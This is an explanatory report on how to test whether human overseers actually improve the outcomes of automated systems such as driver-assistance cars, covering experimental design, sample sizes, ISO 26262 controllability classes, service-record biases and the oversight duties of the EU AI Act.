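The simplest complete test repeats the same machine failure under three conditions. In the first, the person's input takes effect. In the second, the simulator records the input but does not apply it, and the faulty machine carries on. In the third, there is no human input, and an automatic fallback such as emergency braking handles the failure.

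The intervention effect is the difference in average loss between the first two conditions. Comparing the first condition with the third shows whether the person does better than the automatic alternative. For example, if an operator prevents half of the accidents that would happen if the machine were left to fail, and an automatic fallback prevents three quarters of them, the operator reduces accidents but does worse than the fallback.

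If experimenters estimated the losses in the second condition by running the simulation with an empty seat, they would miss what people do before the failure, such as keeping a longer distance from the car in front. Experimenters can feed the ignored input back into the simulation half a second late and measure how much the delay increases the losses. They should use only input given before the person notices that the controls are dead, because after that people press harder or try something else. The second condition should be each person's last, since a driver who has once pressed a dead brake pedal may not rely on it again.

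Many products combine a human and a fallback, so their makers need to test a fourth condition that includes both. Karakaya (2024), in *Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles*, reports four studies of automated cars that reach their limits and bring themselves to a stop. One study compared letting drivers intervene during the stop with blocking them. Karakaya concludes from all four that drivers intervened mainly because they would have chosen a different manoeuvre. An analyst reading the log could easily mistake such an intervention for the correction of an error.

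According to Karakaya, the widely used SAE classification of automated driving lets designers block the driver from intervening at the highest levels of automation to reduce the risk of a crash, while a framework from Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute assumes that drivers can always override continuous automation.

### Choosing the runs

Experimenters vary the time budget, ambiguity and stakes independently. They can set the time budget by choosing how far ahead a hazard first appears. They can vary ambiguity by showing an obvious stalled car in one run and a shape that might be a plastic sheet in another, at the same distance. To raise the stakes without changing the time budget, they can put a pedestrian in the road instead of a traffic cone.

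Experimenters also need runs without a failure, including some that appear to have one, to count false overrides. Suppose a fault occurs on one trip in 10,000 and the driver prevents a crash in three out of four faults, or 75 crashes per million trips. If the driver also makes a false override on one trip in 1,000, and one in 20 of these causes a crash, false overrides cause 50 crashes per million trips and cancel two thirds of the benefit. In a simulator study where half the runs contain a fault, false overrides would barely affect the result unless the experimenters weighted it by how often faults occur in service. As with rare crew errors in control rooms, showing that false overrides are very rare would take thousands of runs.

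A failure can surprise each participant only once, and drivers in the Leeds simulator crashed far less often in their second emergency. Experimenters should therefore analyse the first failure each participant faces separately from later ones, and randomly assign its time budget and level of ambiguity. Results from later failures indicate how well people perform when prepared, which helps predict how a recently trained crew will perform.

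Realistic tests need a very large number of participants to produce enough failures to analyse, because critical failures are rare. Donmez, Pina and Cummings point out in *Evaluation Criteria for Human-Automation Performance Metrics* that some operators never meet one in their whole career.

### How the effect falls with the time budget

The main result is a curve of the intervention effect against the time budget. The table gives invented results for a car that always crashes if nobody responds to the fault.

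| Time budget | Crashes, input applied | Crashes, input ignored | Crashes, fallback alone | Intervention effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 85% | 100% | 40% | 15 points |
| 3 s | 60% | 100% | 30% | 40 points |
| 5 s | 25% | 100% | 25% | 75 points |
| 7 s | 12% | 100% | 25% | 88 points |
| 10 s | 10% | 100% | 25% | 90 points |

The curve can be summarised by its half-value budget, the time budget at which the effect is half as large as it is with ample time. Here the effect levels off at about 90 points, and drivers reach half of that, 45 points, at about 3.3 seconds. Since the units cancel out, half-value budgets can be compared across systems with different kinds of loss.

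With 3.3 seconds to respond, drivers still prevent 45 crashes in every 100 failures, but the fallback would prevent about 70. Drivers do better than the fallback only when they have more than 5 seconds, so the 3.3-second figure does not show when to rely on them.

Experimenters also have to test time budgets long enough for the curve to flatten. If they tested nothing longer than 5 seconds, they would mistake 75 points for the full effect and put the half-value budget at 2.9 seconds. Most driving experiments have stopped before the curve flattened.

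The half-value budget can also show whether people make worse choices when hurried. If time pressure only made them late more often, the effect would fall to half when the budget equalled their median response time plus the time the machine needs to carry out the action. A longer half-value budget suggests that their choices also get worse.

### How many people a test needs

Suppose people avoid 90 per cent of accidents with ample time, and the experimenters want to detect a fall to 70 per cent with a short budget. They usually accept a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference that does not exist, and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one (the test's power). The number of people in each condition is then about

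n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. This gives 59 people per condition. A fall from 90 to 80 per cent would take 197, and a fall to 50 per cent only 17.

The same 59 people per time budget would locate the half-value budget in the table only to within about 0.7 seconds either way.

Testing the variables in combination need not multiply the number of people required. Four time budgets, two levels of ambiguity and two levels of stakes make 16 combinations. With 15 people in each, the experiment needs 240 people and has 60 for each time budget. That is enough to detect a fall of 20 percentage points in the success rate between two budgets, averaged over the other variables. Finding out whether a short budget does more harm when the situation is ambiguous takes many more people. If less time lowered success from 90 to 80 per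 cent in clear situations and from 80 to 50 per cent in ambiguous ones, the experimenters would need about 130 people in each of the four combinations of two time budgets and two levels of ambiguity.

They should also decide beforehand which outcome counts. With ten unrelated measures, each tested at the 5 per cent level, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will show an effect by luck. In *Selecting Metrics to Evaluate Human Supervisory Control Applications*, Pina, Donmez and Cummings (2008) reviewed their own laboratory's experiments and found that they had often collected too many overlapping measures and favoured those that were easy to gather. They recommend at least one measure from each of five classes: the mission's success, the machine's behaviour, the human's behaviour, the human's state beforehand, and how human and machine work together. For a test of human influence,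 the loss should be the main outcome, with response times and attention helping to explain it.

### Twenty drivers on a test track

Real tests are usually much smaller than this. A European code of practice for driver assistance recommends testing a representative sample of 20 drivers and passing the system if all 20 control the situation. That result would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that more than 86 per cent of drivers would do so.

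Wiggerich, in *Development of a Performance-Based Procedure for SAE Level 2 Driver Engagement Assessments*, applied the rule to a Tesla Model 3 on a German test track. Twenty people used Autopilot and 19 drove manually, following another car for about half an hour. The car in front then swerved at 60 km/h to reveal a stationary dummy vehicle. The Tesla's emergency braking could not prevent the collision by itself, so the study also shows the outcome when only the fallback acts.

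Three of the 20 Autopilot drivers hit the dummy, and one collision was enough to fail the test. The other 17 prevented a collision that the car would not have avoided on its own. The intervention effect was therefore 85 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 62 to 97.

None of the manual drivers hit the dummy, but this does not prove that Autopilot made the difference. Wiggerich reports a p-value of 0.079, above the usual 0.05 threshold, and an exact test, which is better suited to such small numbers, gives about 0.23. With only 39 people, a graded outcome such as time to collision can reveal a difference that a count of crashes misses. At the drivers' closest approach to the dummy, time to collision averaged 1.3 seconds with Autopilot and 3.8 seconds without, a difference far too large to be explained by chance.

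But averages can also hide danger. Another of the study's criteria required the average closest approach to be more than one second, and the Autopilot drivers passed it even though half of them came closer than that.

### Controllability classes

Carmakers use such tests to estimate controllability, the ability of the people involved to avoid harm by reacting in time. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, combines controllability with two other ratings, severity and exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous). The three ratings determine how strict the safety requirements are, from level A to level D. The table shows how controllability changes the level when a fault could kill and the situation is common.

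| Class | Meaning | Drivers able to avoid harm | Required level |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | No percentage | None |
| C1 | Simply controllable | At least 99% | B |
| C2 | Normally controllable | At least 90% | C |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Under 90% | D |

The class names and most of the levels come from NHTSA, which used the standard to analyse automated lane centring. The percentages are hard to verify. A manufacturer needs 29 successes in 29 trials to demonstrate 90 per cent, and 299 in 299 to demonstrate 99 per cent. *Objective Controllability Assessment for Unintended ADAS Reactions* (Weitzel, 2013) reports that the industry accepts 20 drivers as sufficient for C2 and commonly relies on expert judgement to separate C1 from C2. Even if 99 per cent of drivers can control a fault, there is an 18 per cent chance that at least one of 20 will not,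 and the design will fail the test.

Unlike the intervention effect, controllability does not compare outcomes with and without the driver. If a fault makes a car drift slowly on an empty road, most drivers will come to no harm whether or not they correct the drift, so a tester who counts only outcomes will rate them all as successful. The controllability classes also ignore false overrides.

The standard assumes that the driver is fit, has ordinary training and is paying attention. Automation makes the last assumption much less safe. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) predicts that controllability will generally rise to C3 from automation Level 3 upwards. In NHTSA's analysis, a Level 2 system that steers too little needs safety integrity level B if the driver is engaged and level D if not. The required engineering effort therefore differs by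 two levels depending on the driver's attention, which nobody has yet measured.

Newer guidance for automated driving is no more quantitative. The code of practice from EUCAR (2022), the European carmakers' research body, covers controllability with yes-or-no questions, such as whether drivers can perceive the car's signals quickly enough to react. Manufacturers can base their final approval on expert assessment, tests with customers, or both.

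Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, propose a stricter standard for cars without a driver. They would rate the automatic fallback by the lower confidence bound of its success rate, and reject any rating that omits the sample size, the definition of failure or the conditions tested. They also want manufacturers to report the gap between what a fallback should achieve by design and what it achieves in a given scene, for example when something blocks the hard shoulder. Three of the paper's six authors work for Torc Robotics, owned by Daimler Truck, and the proposal has no official standing.

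The same reporting rule would be useful for human drivers. The Autopilot drivers' success rate was 85 per cent, but the lower bound at 95 per cent confidence was only 66 per cent.

### Tests in service

Some systems allow testers to plant faults in everyday work. Airport screeners, for instance, see pictures of weapons that software has inserted into X-rays of real bags. The dangerous command that Anthropic showed its testers was also a planted fault. Testers can use planted faults to measure how often people catch an error and how long they take. The method is safe only where a missed fault does no damage, so testers can't use it for steering faults in cars on public roads.

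People who get frequent test faults tend to stay more alert than people who get none, so the test may overstate how well they would otherwise do. They may also learn to recognise the tests. If a screener sees one real weapon a year and one planted picture a week, 98 per cent of apparent weapons are tests, and the screener has good reason to assume that the next one is too. Organisations can reduce this problem by requiring the same response to every suspected fault and revealing the test only afterwards.

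For cars, a manufacturer could instead vary the timing of warnings. Suppose the accepted minimum notice for a takeover request is 10 seconds. Whenever the car detects 12 seconds ahead that it will need the driver, it could randomly either issue the request at once or wait two seconds. Difficult situations would then be equally common in both groups, so any difference in outcomes would come from the timing. If 2 per cent of the later requests and 1 per cent of the earlier ones led to a near miss, the manufacturer would need about 2,300 requests of each kind to detect the difference, which a large fleet could supply.

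Such a trial can't show what happens when drivers have 3 seconds to respond, because no responsible manufacturer would test that on customers. It also leaves out faults that the car detects late, which are probably the most dangerous.

Delays also vary without an experiment. A remote assistant may answer one robotaxi in two seconds and the next in forty because several cars called at once. An analyst can compare how the two cases ended. But long delays are most common in bad conditions, as in the San Francisco power cut, so it would be fairer to compare cars that called from the same area within a few minutes of each other. Their delays depend mostly on which car called first.

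Near misses are much more common than accidents, so a change can show up sooner in near-miss logs than in accident records. Deciding what to count is difficult. If hard braking counts as a near miss, a driver who brakes hard to prevent a crash adds one to the log, and better drivers could have more near misses. Operators who write their own reports leave out events they did not notice and may leave out those they expect to be blamed for.

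### Why helpful interventions can look harmful

The most serious bias in service records arises because people tend to intervene in the worst cases. Suppose a fleet records 1,000 hazardous events, and intervening always halves the risk of an accident.

| | Mild events | Severe events |
|---|---|---|
| Number of events | 900 | 100 |
| Share in which somebody intervenes | 5% | 80% |
| Accident risk without intervention | 1% | 50% |
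| Accident risk with intervention | 0.5% | 25% |

The interventions prevented about 20 accidents. But about 16 per cent of the events with an intervention ended in an accident, compared with 2 per cent of the rest, so intervening appears to make an accident almost eight times as likely.

An analyst can correct for this by comparing events of equal severity, as long as the severity rating uses only sensor data from before anyone intervened. The correction fails if the person reacted to something the sensors missed, such as a child's face behind a parked car. Counterfactual replay avoids comparing different events, but it needs a reliable model of what everyone else would have done.

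Other records make interventions look more effective than they are. Nobody can intervene in an event that is over before they can react, so all the fastest failures count as events without an intervention and raise that group's accident rate. To avoid this, analysts should start timing every event at its first cue. They should also count attempts that came too late, since a log of only completed overrides leaves out slower responses.

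### When a measure becomes a target

People judged by a measure will try to improve it, and they can often do so without improving the outcome. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's institutions, gives two examples in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In Poland, advisers at job centres could override an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into categories, but some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to check automated debt notices to welfare recipients, but they had targets for how many to issue, and many notices went out without proper review.

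A low override rate in the Polish job centres therefore partly reflected what managers would tolerate. A minimum rate would not have solved the problem, because advisers could have met it by overriding decisions that did not matter.

The half-value budget can also be manipulated. A second group of drivers might prevent only 20 crashes in every 100 failures with ample time, and 10 with two seconds. Their half-value budget would be two seconds, which looks better than the 3.3 seconds in the table above, even though the drivers in that table prevent more crashes at both time budgets. The full effect should therefore be reported beside the half-value budget.

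A manufacturer can also repeat a small test until it passes. A system that 90 per cent of drivers can control has a 12 per cent chance of passing a test in which all 20 drivers must control it. With five attempts, the chance of passing at least once is 48 per cent. The choice of situation gives the manufacturer even more scope to influence the result. Weitzel warns that describing a dangerous situation in more detail makes it rarer on paper, which can lower the safety level it seems to require. For example, "a wet bend at night with a lorry in the next lane" is rarer than "a wet bend".

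Independent testers could prevent much of this by choosing the situations themselves, keeping them secret until the test and publishing every attempt. They would still need to change the situations regularly, or designers would tune their systems to the known ones.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system safely. For remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

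These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). Cars and aircraft mostly remain under their own safety laws.

Article 14 sets no response time or success rate and does not require a comparison of outcomes with and without the overseer. Article 9 comes closer, since it requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds they set in advance, and to check that these systems meet the Act's requirements, including those on oversight. But providers choose the metrics, so a provider could test whether users find the stop button and never test whether they press it in time. ISO 26262 does require an assessment of what proportion of drivers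 can avoid harm, but it accepts estimates and includes no test condition without the driver for comparison.

The EDPS goes further and calls oversight effective only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. A three-condition test would measure that impact. However, the EDPS states that its document offers no legal interpretation, so companies cannot take this criterion as the meaning of "effectively" in Article 14.

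Such a test would also have to specify whose losses count. The EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals made decisions about hiring and lending. Participants were no more likely to follow an AI system designed to be fair than one that was not, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. If the test counted only the company's losses, overseers like these could score well while doing nothing for the applicants the law is meant to protect.
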